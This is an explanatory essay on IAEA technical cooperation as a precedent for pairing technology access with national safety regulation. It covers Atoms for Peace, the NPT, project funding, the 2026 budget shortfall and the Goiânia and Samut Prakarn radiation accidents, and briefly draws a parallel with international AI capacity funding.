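# IAEA technical cooperation as a precedent for pairing access to technology with safety capacity

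## The IAEA and the Atoms for Peace bargain

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna and founded in 1957. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology, sets safety standards for that use, and inspects nuclear material to check that governments do not turn it into weapons. It had 169 member states at the end of 2017. Many of them know the IAEA less for its inspections than for its Technical Cooperation Programme, which gives equipment, training, fellowships and expert advice to member states that ask for them. The programme assisted 138 countries in 2015, and health took the largest share, according to *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019), a textbook from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States.

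### The uses and their hazards

Most of this help concerns radiation rather than electricity. In radiotherapy, a hospital aims a beam from a strong radioactive source, often cobalt-60, at a tumour. The IAEA describes the source as a cylinder a few centimetres across, which sits inside a large shield in a room with thick walls. The shield and walls allow staff to work next door all day, but a few minutes close to the unshielded source can kill.

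Factories use much weaker sources in gauges. A gauge sends radiation through a pipe, tank or sheet of steel, and a detector on the far side measures how much gets through, which tells the operator how full the tank is or how thick the steel is. Few gauges could kill anyone quickly, though the stronger ones can injure. The trouble is that a company can forget it owns a gauge, because gauges are small and can sit on a production line for decades.

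In agriculture, plant breeders irradiate seeds to cause mutations and keep the few useful ones. Rosenthal and colleagues cite a hardy rice that the Institute of Agricultural Genetics in Hanoi developed with radiation and IAEA support. Pest controllers irradiate male insects until they are sterile, then release so many that most wild females mate without producing offspring. Neither the rice nor the insects are radioactive afterwards. The danger is in the irradiator, the shielded machine used to treat the seeds and insects, because its radiation source can be as deadly as the one in a radiotherapy room.

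An IAEA safety guide puts all these sources on one scale. It gives each radioactive substance a value D, the activity (the rate at which its atoms decay) that could cause severe injury if the source were not under control. Dividing a source's actual activity, A, by D gives a ratio, which is the main basis for sorting sources into five categories. Category 1 starts at A/D = 1,000 and includes radiotherapy machines and irradiators. Category 2 runs from 10 to 1,000 and includes the portable sources that engineers use to take X-ray-like images of welds. Spending hours to days near one of these without shielding could be fatal, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's plain-language entry *category of radioactive sources*. Industrial gauges mostly fall in category 3 (1 to 10) or category 4 (0.01 to 1). The IAEA acknowledges that the boundaries rest partly on judgement. But a hospital's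 source and a factory's gauge can differ in A/D by a factor of a hundred thousand, so a sensible regulator will spend more time on the hospital's source.

Reactors add the risk that their materials will be used to make nuclear weapons. A research reactor produces neutrons for experiments, training and making medical isotopes. A power reactor makes electricity, has a far larger core, and can contaminate land well beyond its fence in a serious accident. Both run on uranium and leave plutonium in their used fuel. Unlike cobalt-60, either material can go into a nuclear explosive with the right processing. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

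The nuclear field distinguishes between safety, security and safeguards. The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines safety as operating properly, preventing accidents and limiting the harm when one happens. Security deals with deliberate acts such as theft and sabotage. The IAEA concedes that there is no exact line between the two. A locked door, for example, serves both. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. A regulatory body is the national authority with legal powers to license and inspect users of radiation or nuclear material and to enforce the rules.

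If a cobalt machine's shield jams open, that is a safety failure; theft of the source is a security failure. Safeguards do not apply, because cobalt is not nuclear material as safeguards define it. IAEA safeguards inspectors therefore have no role in much of what the agency gives countries, and any protection has to come from each country's own regulatory body.

### From the 1953 speech to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

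The United States first tried to keep its nuclear technology secret. A 1946 law barred cooperation with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that enforceable international safeguards existed. The American monopoly still ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a nuclear device, and Britain tested one in 1952.

In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissionable material to a new international agency. The agency would store and guard the material and allocate it to peaceful work in agriculture, medicine and other fields. A special purpose would be to provide electricity to "the power-starved areas of the world". The plan was also meant to reduce the stockpiles available for bombs. Eisenhower recommended it partly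 because it could start without the quarrels that any scheme of worldwide inspection would provoke. He promised that the stored material would be protected against surprise seizure, but did not mention laws or regulators in the receiving countries.

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Röhrlich describes Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace initiative as an effort to share civilian technology and stop weapons spreading. Röhrlich also describes it as an attempt to legitimise nuclear development despite its risks, draw public attention away from military uses of nuclear technology, and shape the emerging world order.

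After Congress rewrote the law in 1954, the United States began signing bilateral cooperation agreements without waiting for the new agency, and by 1960 it had more than twenty. These agreements required recipients to use what they received only for peaceful purposes, under safeguards, but did not bar them from building weapons on their own. Meanwhile, negotiations on the agency's founding treaty, the Statute, began among eight Western countries, four of which were included because they mined uranium. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined later. The Statute entered into force on 29 July 1957, the day Canada, France, Australia and Brazil, among others, deposited their ratifications (United Nations, 1957).

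The fuel bank at the centre of the speech never became important, because uranium turned out to be plentiful and most governments preferred to buy directly from a producing country. The IAEA was left with what had been the supporting parts of the plan: training, expert advice, standards and inspection.

The other half of the history is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology was a late addition. The 1961 UN resolution calling for such a treaty, the first American and Soviet drafts, and the five principles that the General Assembly set for the talks in 1965 all left it out. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, it was added because many states without nuclear weapons, especially developing countries, were unlikely to support a treaty that did not acknowledge their right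 to the technology.

The resulting bargain is in Articles II to IV of the text that the UN's disarmament office publishes, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. A state that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promises not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons (Article II). It also accepts IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities (Article III). In return, Article IV affirms its "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as it respects the ban on weapons, and all parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Those able to help must also cooperate in developing peaceful applications, with due consideration for the developing areas of the world. (The nuclear powers separately promise, in Article VI, to pursue negotiations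 on disarmament.)

Article IV sets no amount or deadline for assistance, and a government cannot use it to demand a particular reactor. Countries have argued ever since about how much it obliges suppliers to provide. In 2015 the Non-Aligned Movement, a group made up largely of developing countries, was still rejecting any attempt to discourage peaceful nuclear work on the ground that it was "sensitive". Statistical evidence is needed to judge whether the exchange restrained states at all or helped some of them towards a bomb.

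The Statute requires less of governments than the treaty does. A government that receives help with a project under Article XI of the IAEA Statute agrees that the help will not further any military purpose and accepts safeguards on that project. The Statute does not require it to renounce nuclear weapons or to accept safeguards on the rest of its nuclear programme.

### The other pairing

None of the treaty's eleven articles deals with accidents or with who licenses radiation users. A country could comply fully and still have no official who knows how many cobalt sources its hospitals own.

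A second, much less famous pairing addresses that gap by combining access to the technology with the capacity to regulate it. Along with the machine, the country gets, or must show that it already has, a radiation law, a regulatory body that can license and inspect, and people trained to staff it. The politics are quite different from those of the weapons bargain, in which a state gives something up to reassure other states and the worry is that it will cheat. With radiation safety, the people at risk are mostly the state's own patients, workers and neighbours, and the state gives up nothing it would want to keep, except perhaps the convenience of not being inspected. The more likely problem is that a willing government has no money for inspectors and nobody qualified to hire.

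The legal basis for this pairing is the IAEA Statute. Article III authorises the IAEA to set safety standards that protect people's health and keep the danger to life and property low, and to have the operations it assists follow them. Under Article XI, the Board of Governors, the member states that oversee the IAEA's work, must consider whether a project's proposed health and safety standards are adequate before approving it. Article XII allows the IAEA to require the recipient to follow the safety measures it prescribes, to send inspectors to check compliance, and to suspend assistance or take back equipment if the recipient does not correct violations within a reasonable time.

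On paper, the IAEA could have policed the safety of everything it supplied, but Rosenthal and colleagues write that it has never used its authority to verify safety during its on-site inspections and probably never will. Someone else has to inspect, most obviously the national regulatory body. Yet the drafters of 1956 did not ask for one. They told the Board to look at the standards proposed for the project. The Board could consider whether the country had a law or even one inspector to enforce those standards only under "such other matters as may be relevant", the last item on its list. The IAEA therefore had to work out the second pairing later, in practice, with standards that bind a state directly only where the IAEA is assisting it.

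### Promoter and standard-setter at once

The Statute gives the IAEA two duties that can conflict. Article II directs it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. Article III directs it to set safety standards and see that they are applied in the projects it assists. Suppose a health ministry in a country with no radiation law asks for a cobalt machine. If the IAEA refuses, cancer patients go without treatment that it exists to spread. If it agrees, it puts a category 1 source in a place where no authority will check the shielding or notice when the hospital closes. The same Board is responsible for both duties, and the Statute forbids it to attach political or economic conditions incompatible with the Statute's terms and requires due observance of sovereign rights. An official who is judged by completed projects has an obvious reason to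 approve the request.

The United States had this problem at home, where the 1954 law made its Atomic Energy Commission the promoter and regulator of the civil nuclear industry and the owner of its fuel. As the industry matured, more people came to believe that these roles conflicted. The Commission first assigned them to separate staff, and in 1975 the government dissolved the Commission and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

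Critics have proposed separating promotion from safety at the IAEA too, without success. Rosenthal and colleagues explain this by the IAEA's reputation for objectivity and caution in promoting nuclear power. Some member states dislike nuclear power altogether, and major suppliers want to limit the spread of sensitive technology, so the organisation faces internal pressure to restrain its promotion. This explanation has some merit, but it applies to the IAEA's record on reactors and the fuel cycle. No bloc of member states opposes radiotherapy, so there is no similar restraint on hospital cobalt machines or factory gauges, which are a large part of what technical cooperation delivers. The comparison with the American commission is also imperfect, because the IAEA does not license anyone and cannot shut a clinic. It can attach safety conditions to its own help, and having both duties may help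 it do so, since a ministry that wants equipment has a reason to listen to whoever supplies it.

This double role is part of why people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) look to the IAEA. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, cited its creation to the US Senate as a precedent for regulating a technology, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has also proposed an agency along its lines. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, object that the two technologies are very different and that the nuclear model would serve AI badly. Röhrlich thinks nuclear history offers lessons but no blueprints. Much of that debate concerns the first pairing, because it is about controlling dangerous AI. Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model*, come closer to the second by asking what AI governance can learn from an agency that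 both promotes and controls a technology. The UN has proposals for a fund for AI capacity, meaning international money for computing power, data, skills and institutions in developing countries. Anyone planning such funding faces a version of the cobalt machine problem, because they would be paying for access to a technology in countries that may have very few people able to test it and few legal powers to act on the results. The IAEA has supplied radiation equipment to countries in that position for decades, and has had to decide more than once whether to supply it before a regulator was in place.

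## How projects are chosen and paid for

The Technical Cooperation Programme runs in two-year cycles, and planning for each one starts well over a year before it opens. If a country with no radiotherapy wants its first machine, the health ministry's request has to get through its own government, the IAEA's staff in Vienna, the Board of Governors and a purchasing office. Any of them could ask who will regulate the machine, though some are much better placed than others to insist on an answer.

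### From request to delivery

The request starts from the Country Programme Framework, in which a government and the IAEA agree on the goals that the country's projects should serve, usually for about five years. A government that lists cancer care as a priority has a basis for requesting a radiotherapy machine. It could also list a radiation law or a regulatory body, and this is the easiest time to do so because nobody has yet promised the hospital anything. But the ministries that want to use radiation are likely to have the most influence in these talks. A regulator with three employees will struggle to compete with them, and many countries in this position have no regulator.

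The health ministry then writes a project concept, a short paper that describes the problem, the intended result and a rough cost. A National Liaison Officer, who coordinates the programme inside the country, sends it to Vienna along with concepts from other ministries. Some choices made at this stage, such as the type of machine, are important for safety even though they don't look like safety choices. A cobalt machine contains a category 1 radioactive source that stays dangerous for decades, even if the hospital closes. A linear accelerator makes its beam with electricity, so it has no source that could be stolen or abandoned. It can still overdose a patient, and it needs steady power and maintenance engineers, which is why a poor hospital might reasonably prefer cobalt. The ministry also decides whether to ask for training for medical physicists (who measure and calculate doses) and for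 inspectors, and leaving both out makes the project look cheaper.

The IAEA's Secretariat, its permanent staff in Vienna, reviews the concept and helps the country turn it into a full design with a budget and a timetable. One officer manages all of the country's projects, while a technical officer who knows radiotherapy judges whether this one is technically sound. A safety objection probably has its best chance at this stage, because the staff understand the subject and can request a redesign before the Board's diplomats have a stake in the outcome. They can ask whether the hospital employs a physicist, how thick the treatment room's walls will be, and whether any national authority will inspect them. The IAEA has also attached formal conditions about national regulation to projects that use radiation sources, and its staff screen proposals for weapons risk.

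The finished project proposals go to the Board's Technical Assistance and Cooperation Committee in November, and the full Board then approves the programme. The Board has to consider each project's safety standards at this stage. But the programme proposed for 2026–27 contained 452 projects, and a committee of diplomats cannot examine all the treatment rooms, laboratories and greenhouses involved, so it has to trust the Secretariat's review. A governor who wanted to delay a hospital's machine because there was no inspector would also have to oppose another member state, which may have a vote on the governor's own projects next time.

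(Some requests do not wait for the cycle. In June 2026 G-77 and China (2026), the Group of 77 being the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN, backed discussions on a possible off-cycle project for health, agriculture and water in the Palestinian territories.)

After approval, the IAEA normally buys the equipment and ships it to the country rather than sending money. This gives the agency another form of leverage, because it can decline to ship a radioactive source until the national authority has licensed the hospital to possess it. Delivery is often slow for other reasons. The G-77 and China complain of delayed or refused equipment, and of visa restrictions that keep out trainees and experts from developing countries. Visa delays can create a safety problem in radiotherapy, since a machine may reach the hospital while the physicist who should calibrate it is still waiting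 for a visa to train abroad.

Once the machine is treating patients, the IAEA has much less influence. It could still take the equipment back under the Statute, but removing a working machine from a country's only radiotherapy department would harm the people the safety rules are supposed to protect. So the safety questions have to come early if they are to change anything.

In June 2025 Director General Rafael Grossi reported that more than 90 member states had asked for help under Rays of Hope, a cancer care initiative the IAEA launched in 2022 (*IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*). The initiative had provided linear accelerators to Kenya, Malawi and Niger, and scanners to Benin and Senegal. Technical cooperation also includes training. In 2024 the IAEA supported 1,783 fellowships and scientific visits and ran 180 regional and interregional training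 courses.

### Four kinds of money

A single project can draw on several sources of funding, and members contribute to them on different terms. The table shows the amounts the IAEA planned for 2026 in *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025).

| Money | Who pays, and on what terms | Planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular budget | All members, as compulsory dues | €442.1 million |
| Technical Cooperation Fund | All members, as voluntary contributions with a suggested share for each | €92.1 million |
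| Extrabudgetary contributions to technical cooperation | Governments, organisations and companies that choose to give | €35.0 million |
| National participation costs | Countries that receive projects | €2.0 million |

The regular budget mostly pays for the IAEA itself. Of its operating portion, 39% goes to nuclear verification, which is chiefly safeguards, 10% (€42.8 million) to nuclear safety and security, and 7% (€31.1 million) to managing technical cooperation. The regular budget therefore normally pays the specialist who checks the plans for a new treatment room, while the Fund or a donation covers the machine. A shortage in either source can leave a country without one or the other.

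The Technical Cooperation Fund, a pool of voluntary national contributions, pays for most projects. Members agree on a target each year, and each has a suggested share that roughly follows its dues. In 2024 the shares ranged from €960 for the smallest states to €24 million, or 25% of the target, for the United States. Members have no legal obligation to contribute, but a country that receives projects owes one compulsory charge, the national participation cost. This is 5% of the value of its national programme, and the country must pay at least half of it before the IAEA can sign contracts for its projects.

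Extrabudgetary contributions are those donors make outside the Fund and the regular budget, often for a purpose they specify. According to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025), these contributions to technical cooperation were €11.9 million in 2015, €44.1 million in 2020 and €34.1 million in 2024. Their share of the programme's resources rose from about 15% to about 25% between 2015 and 2024.

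Part of the explanation is how rich members treat the regular budget. nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the agency, traces this to the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of the largest, mainly Western, contributors to the UN system. From the 1980s the group pressed for budgets that rose no faster than inflation, and later for no rise at all in cash terms. Governments could then pay separately for programmes they thought vital and keep control of the money. The 2026–27 budget follows the same pattern. The Secretariat proposed an increase in line with inflation, but members agreed to a freeze that cut €51 million from the proposal over two years. For 2026 the IAEA lists another €159.4 million of operating work that it wants to do but can do only if donors fund it.

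Technical cooperation totalled €135.4 million in 2024 for 151 countries and territories, an average of about €0.9 million each. A linear accelerator with its installation and training can cost more than that. The Board therefore approves some projects, or parts of projects, without funding. The IAEA calls these "footnote-a/" projects, after the mark beside them in the programme. They wait until a donor funds them or the recipient government pays for them itself, which the IAEA calls government cost-sharing.

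Donors can choose which unfunded work to pay for, so a project may get its equipment without the safety training meant to go with it. For example, a donor might fund a hospital's scanner but not the course for inspectors, even if the Board approved both. Project design can reduce this risk by making the purchase depend on the training, provided that the IAEA is willing to tell a donor that the scanner has to wait.

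### Who pays into the Fund

The Fund collected 95% of its €96 million target in 2024, although 50 of the 177 members with a share that year paid nothing. Another 16 paid part of their share, and 111 paid in full or more. In 2007, when the target was $80 million, a similar number of members (47) paid nothing.

The two facts are consistent because most of the countries that paid nothing had tiny shares. Summing the IAEA's country figures gives a total of about €3.7 million for the 50 non-payers, out of €96 million, and Spain's share alone was more than half of that. Thirty-four of the 50 had shares below €10,000. A few non-payers, such as New Zealand and Iceland, could certainly have afforded their shares. Cameroon, by contrast, paid more than five times its share. Non-payment does not necessarily stop a country from getting equipment. Malawi, one of the three countries to which Grossi reported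 sending an accelerator, paid none of its €1,920 share for 2024.

Attainment, the amount paid into the Fund as a percentage of its target, stayed between 92% and 99% in every year from 2015 to 2024. It reached 99.6% in 2025, according to comments by the G-77 and China on that year's Technical Cooperation Report. They also noted "with concern" that both total new resources for the programme and new extrabudgetary money fell in 2025. Although payments to the Fund are voluntary, they have been steadier than the extrabudgetary gifts that have supplied much of the programme's growth. The same weakness had already appeared on a larger scale in 2024, when the IAEA's accounts showed that voluntary contributions to all of its work fell by €31.9 million, or 11.4%.

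A high figure at the end of December can hide two other problems, late payment and dependence on two large contributors. At the end of October 2025 the Fund had received about 72% of that year's target, and the rest arrived in the last two months. Pledges come late as well. The IAEA's *Informe sobre las Contribuciones Prometidas al Fondo de Cooperación Técnica para 2026* (2025) counted pledges from only 86 members by mid-September 2025, two months before the Board was due to approve projects for the following year. The United States and China together supplied about 41% of what the Fund collected in 2024. Full payment by every small non-payer would add very little to the Fund, but the IAEA could not absorb a year of poor payment from either of these two countries.

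### The 2026 cash shortage

In 2026 the late payments left the regular budget short. In June, Grossi told the Board that the IAEA could cover its operations only until mid-August. European governments responded in the EU's statement on the agency's finances, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), that more than half of the members had not yet paid their dues, including those with the largest assessments. The United States and China together owe about 45% of the regular budget, and nuclear-news blames both for paying increasingly late. The crisis was still unresolved when the members met in Vienna in September.

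The only penalty for not paying dues is the loss of voting rights, which applies only when a member is more than two years in arrears. A large contributor can therefore cause real damage by paying many months late every year without coming close to losing its vote.

The €42.8 million safety and security programme depends on these dues. Its work includes safety standards, training, help with emergency planning, visits by foreign experts to review national regulators, and monitoring of the water that Japan releases from the Fukushima plant. The commentary on nuclear-news also lists the staff stationed at Ukraine's front-line Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant among the services that the missing money puts at risk. Neither the commentary nor the EU's statement names particular missions that the IAEA would cancel. The agency seems unlikely to start with Zaporizhzhia, because it is so closely watched.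 Courses and expert visits are easier to postpone, and new regulators in poor countries rely on them.

The split between the pots therefore affects more than accounting. The Fund entered 2026 after its best collection in at least a decade, so money for machines was in reasonable shape just as money for the people who review and follow up on them was running out. This imbalance arose because a few finance ministries paid the Fund more or less on time but paid their other bill late, not because anyone chose it.

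### What governments ask for

The programme's balance between equipment and safety depends mainly on what governments request. A minister with only one request to make has little reason to use it for inspectors, because their work is less visible to the public. Patients and their families notice a new radiotherapy department, and farmers notice a better crop, but when inspectors do their work well, few people outside the hospitals and factories they visit hear of them.

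The spending figures support this only in part. In 2010 safety received 18.4% of technical cooperation spending, ahead of the popular fields of health (17.9%) and agriculture (14%). So governments do request safety projects, or at least accept them when somebody offers to pay. By 2024 the order had changed, and Grossi listed health and nutrition first, food and agriculture second, and nuclear knowledge development and management third. Health and food each outranked safety that year, so together they must have received more than twice as much.

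The EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2026), a statement on technical cooperation from the same June meeting, lists safety and security among the three largest fields for 2025, along with health and nutrition and food and agriculture. It says these three "continue" to be the largest, which does not match Grossi's list for 2024, so the two sources may group projects differently. Safety and security's move from first place in 2010 to about third now is probably real, but a change of one place from year to year could easily come from differences in how projects are classified.

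These categories also miss some safety spending and don't always show where it is lacking. A radiotherapy project that trains two physicists to check doses counts as health, as does a hospital project with no such training. The radiotherapy project may prevent more injuries than a seminar on regulation that counts as safety.

The Group of 77 and China defend the demand-led system, arguing that the IAEA's main statutory function is to promote and transfer nuclear technology. Governments set out their needs in the Country Programme Frameworks, and the group considers the existing rules for screening proposals sufficient. They do not want the agency to require projects to fit the UN's Sustainable Development Goals or UN development plans for individual countries, and they object to "any form of conditionality". They also hold that each state is solely responsible for nuclear safety within its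 borders, and that the IAEA can give advice when the state requests it.

There is also a good practical argument for letting countries choose their own projects. A ministry that asked for a project is more likely to staff it and pay for its repairs than one that accepted somebody else's idea because it was free. Officials in Vienna may also be wrong about what a country needs most. If a country has no radiotherapy, waiting for a perfect regulator will certainly do great harm to people with cancer, whereas starting treatment under an imperfect one may do none.

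The donors do not reject demand-led choice, and the EU explicitly supports it. But the EU also asks for "further prioritisation", more transparency to avoid duplicated work, and indicators that outsiders can verify. In *Agenda item 3* (2026), Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna asks for the money to go primarily to the countries with the greatest development needs, and for the IAEA to look at how projects are distributed as well as at the quality of each one. The reasoning behind both positions is that requests exceed the money available, so somebody is setting priorities whether or not anyone admits it. Without a stated rule, the money may go to the countries whose officials are most practised at writing project concepts that the IAEA will like.

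Neither the EU nor Australia asks for safety to come first. The initiatives the EU praises deal with cancer, animal-borne disease, food and plastic pollution. Australia's account of its own contributions mentions groundwater and a cancer centre. Donor governments answer to voters too, and a cancer machine is as easy to explain to voters in Australia or Spain as in Malawi. The choice between hospitals and inspectors therefore doesn't divide poor countries from rich ones. Giving donors more say would probably change which countries and diseases get attention, but it might do little for regulators unless a donor cared about regulation.

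The Group overstates its case when it calls conditionality inconsistent with the Statute. The Statute provides for safety conditions and bans only political and economic ones that conflict with its terms. Requiring an assisted hospital to have a licence for its radiation source is therefore an application of the Statute. The Group seems to recognise some of this difference. It says that nuclear security should not be a prerequisite for projects, but says only that safety should not "hamper" the promotion and transfer of technology. That wording leaves room for a safety requirement that a country can meet in reasonable time and with help.

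The Group is at least partly right about money. It accepts extrabudgetary contributions but says that they cannot be a reliable source of funding and must not replace the Fund. Their rise and fall since 2015 supports the claim that they are unreliable. Unpredictable funding is especially bad for regulators, because a government cannot hire career inspectors on a grant that may end next year. nuclear-news adds that these contributions can give donors disproportionate influence over the agency's priorities. Donors would probably reply that parliaments will pay for a named cancer centre but would never add the same sum to a general fund, and that a project with conditions is better than no project. That may well be true of the first contribution, but it is less convincing when the same governments froze the regular budget and then offered contributions to fill the gaps.

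The Group also complains that technical cooperation is underfunded compared with the IAEA's "non-promotional" work. The 2026 operating budget does give safeguards verification €171.4 million, compared with the €92.1 million expected from the Fund for projects. But safety and security together get €42.8 million, less than half the amount expected from the Fund. A poor country that wants both machines and inspectors gains nothing if technical cooperation grows at the expense of the safety budget.

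The two sides may be closer than their statements suggest. The Group asks the IAEA to consider requests for "enabling infrastructure", and it values help with strengthening national safety systems. A donor could support both by paying for the machine, the physicist's training and the regulator's first inspections as a single project that the government has requested. But somebody in the country has to include the inspections in the request. A regulatory body can argue for its own budget, but in a country without one, the health ministry writes the project concept by itself and may leave out the inspections without knowing it.

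## Goiânia and the problem of lost radiation sources

An orphan source is a radioactive source that no authority controls because it was lost, abandoned, stolen or never registered. The most notorious one came from a cancer clinic in Goiânia, a Brazilian city of about a million people. In 1987 it killed four people and contaminated about 250. The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) reconstructs the accident from interviews and from information supplied by experts the Brazilian government had designated.

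### The accident

The Instituto Goiano de Radioterapia was a private clinic with two treatment machines, one containing cobalt-60 and the other caesium-137. Around the end of 1985 it stopped operating at its old address. A new partnership moved the cobalt machine to other premises, but ownership of the remaining contents was in dispute and the caesium machine stayed behind. Nobody properly notified the National Nuclear Energy Commission (CNEN), which had licensed the clinic. Most of the building was soon rubble, but the derelict treatment rooms still stood, and vagrants apparently used them.

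The source was 93 grams of caesium chloride, a salt that crumbles and dissolves easily, inside a steel capsule about five centimetres wide. Caesium-137 takes 30 years to lose half its activity, so the source still had more than two thirds of its 1971 strength. A person standing a metre from the unshielded source would have received about 4.6 gray (a unit of absorbed radiation dose) in an hour. The four people who died received an estimated 4.5 to 6 gray.

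Between 10 and 13 September 1987, two men who hoped to find something valuable removed the part of the machine that held the source and took it home in a wheelbarrow. Both were soon vomiting and blamed something they had eaten. On 15 September, a doctor diagnosed one of them, who also had a swollen hand, with an allergic reaction to bad food. The other kept working on the assembly under a mango tree. He pierced the capsule with a screwdriver, scooped out some of the powder and tried to light it, thinking it might be gunpowder.

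On 18 September they sold the pieces to the manager of a junkyard, who noticed that night that the powder glowed blue. He took it into his house, and over the next three days neighbours and relatives came to look. He and a friend gave away fragments the size of rice grains, and some people rubbed the powder on their skin like carnival glitter. On 24 September the manager's brother put fragments on the table during a meal, and his six-year-old daughter handled them while she ate. She died, as did the manager's wife and two employees who had worked on the assembly to extract its lead. The manager survived an estimated dose of 7 gray, possibly because he spent more time out of the house and so received it in stages.

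The manager's wife connected the illnesses with the powder. On 28 September she and an employee put the remains of the source in a bag and took it by bus to the city's public health department, where she told a doctor that it was "killing her family". The doctor left the bag on his desk for a while, then moved it to a chair in the courtyard. The same day, a doctor at the Tropical Diseases Hospital, where several victims were patients, began to suspect radiation. The next morning a medical physicist who happened to be visiting Goiânia borrowed a radiation monitor from a government office that prospected for uranium. The reading went off the scale while he was still some distance from the health department, so he assumed the monitor was broken and went back for another. He arrived just in time to stop the fire brigade from throwing the source into a river.

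CNEN's emergency co-ordinator landed in Goiânia half an hour after midnight on 30 September, nearly twelve days after the sale to the junkyard. Monitoring teams checked about 112,000 people and found contamination on or in 249 of them. Twenty people needed hospital treatment, and 28 suffered radiation burns. The authorities moved 200 people out of 41 houses, demolished seven homes and dug up topsoil. The clean-up lasted until March 1988.

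About 31 cubic centimetres of salt produced 3,500 cubic metres of radioactive waste. The IAEA attributes this volume to very strict clean-up limits, which the authorities chose under political and public pressure. The initial limits were roughly a tenth of the lowest levels at which international guidance recommended acting. Fear also cut sales of the state's main products, such as cattle, cereals and cotton, by a quarter. Some of the cost therefore came from the reaction to the accident and had little to do with protecting health, though the government had just lost track of a source and could not easily ask the public to trust it.

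### Where control failed

Licensing was the part of the regulatory system that worked. Before a clinic could open, CNEN reviewed its plans, checked that its staff had passed examinations in radiation protection, and inspected the finished rooms. The Goiânia clinic went through this procedure in 1971.

A 1975 law moved responsibility for inspecting medical facilities to the federal health ministry, and a 1976 decree passed it on to the state health departments, some of which inspected more thoroughly than others. CNEN knew about the source, but the state health department was responsible for inspecting it. An inspector who visited at any time in the 20 months after the clinic closed would have found the radiation machine in a ruined building.

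The licensee had to give notice if the clinic closed. The licence made a physicist and one of the clinic's partners, a physician, jointly responsible for reporting any significant change. The system therefore relied most on the clinic's owners when the clinic was breaking up and they had the least reason to care about its paperwork.

CNEN had the source in its inventory, but this could not make up for their silence. Clinics that were running normally did not report to CNEN either, so it could not tell when one had closed. The IAEA suggested a cheap remedy in which each licensee would send the regulator a postcard whenever it checked a strong source, and a missing postcard would prompt a visit. The records also lacked details needed in the emergency, and the response team had trouble confirming the chemical form of the caesium, which determines how far it can spread.

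Brazil had emergency plans for its nuclear power plant at Angra and for small accidents, such as those in transport, but none for radioactive powder spread across a city. Once the response began, it was fast, partly because earlier IAEA technical cooperation had helped to build laboratories and train staff. One of the physicians sent to Goiânia had finished a three-month IAEA fellowship on radiation accidents only months before. The long delay came before the response, when doctors who had no reason to expect radiation injuries diagnosed allergies and tropical disease.

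The IAEA concluded that Brazil had an appropriate regulatory system with rules and inspections, and that no such system can replace the licensee's own responsibility. This conclusion is fair as a statement of legal duty but generous to the government, whose chosen experts supplied the information. CNEN was blunter in its own list of lessons, which said that an inspection programme is effective only if it comes with some kind of enforcement, such as personal liability for the licence holder.

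Goiânia is therefore an awkward example of technology arriving before regulation. A regulator had approved the machine, and control lapsed 14 years later. The clinic was also a private buyer of an Italian machine, so a safety condition that applied only to IAEA projects would not have covered it.

### A regulator that had been told

Thailand's accident in 2000 was similar, except that the authorities had more warning. According to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Samut Prakarn* (2002), a Bangkok hospital stopped using a cobalt-60 machine in 1994. The manufacturer, Siemens, no longer made such machines, and the Canadian company that supplied the replacement would not accept another firm's source. The hospital had no room to store the old machine and sold it to the Canadian company's local agent. The agent had no licence for it, and neither party told the regulator, the Office of Atomic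 Energy for Peace.

The regulator had several chances to find out that the agent was storing sources without a licence. In 1993 the agent asked about storing more disused machines, and the regulator advised it to get a licence or hand its sources over. In 1996 an inspector who visited before an export shipment apparently discovered three unlicensed sources. The agent still had them three years later, when it lost its warehouse lease and moved them to a disused car park. The fence had gaps, and local residents played football near the machines.

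Scrap collectors obtained part of one machine in January 2000. It carried a radiation symbol they did not recognise and a warning in a language they could not read. On 1 February a worker at a junkyard in Samut Prakan, near Bangkok, cut into the part with a torch, and the source fell out unnoticed. Ten people received high doses, and three junkyard workers died. Doctors at the local hospital suspected radiation on 18 February and telephoned the regulator, whose officers found the junkyard that evening. An emergency team recovered the source about 29 hours later, using an electromagnet on a bamboo pole.

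Thailand's regulator had eight inspectors for about 650 licences and admitted that it could not carry out its annual inspections effectively. More inspectors would probably have helped, but the IAEA found that the office also had too few staff to follow up on what it already knew. Following up would also have required somewhere to put the sources. The regulator accepted disused sources for storage but charged private companies, which could keep a machine in a car park for free. The IAEA judged that Thailand's rules, though old, should have been sufficient "if fully implemented".

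The same office was responsible for both promoting and regulating atomic energy. That may have weakened its enforcement, but the shortage of staff and the lack of a cheap way to dispose of old sources are enough to explain the failure.

Lost radiation sources were still a problem in Thailand in 2023, when a 25-kilogram cylinder containing caesium-137 went missing from a power plant that had used it to measure ash in a silo. Castanet, a Canadian news site, reported that police suspected someone had stolen it to sell as scrap.

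### Delhi and Western Australia

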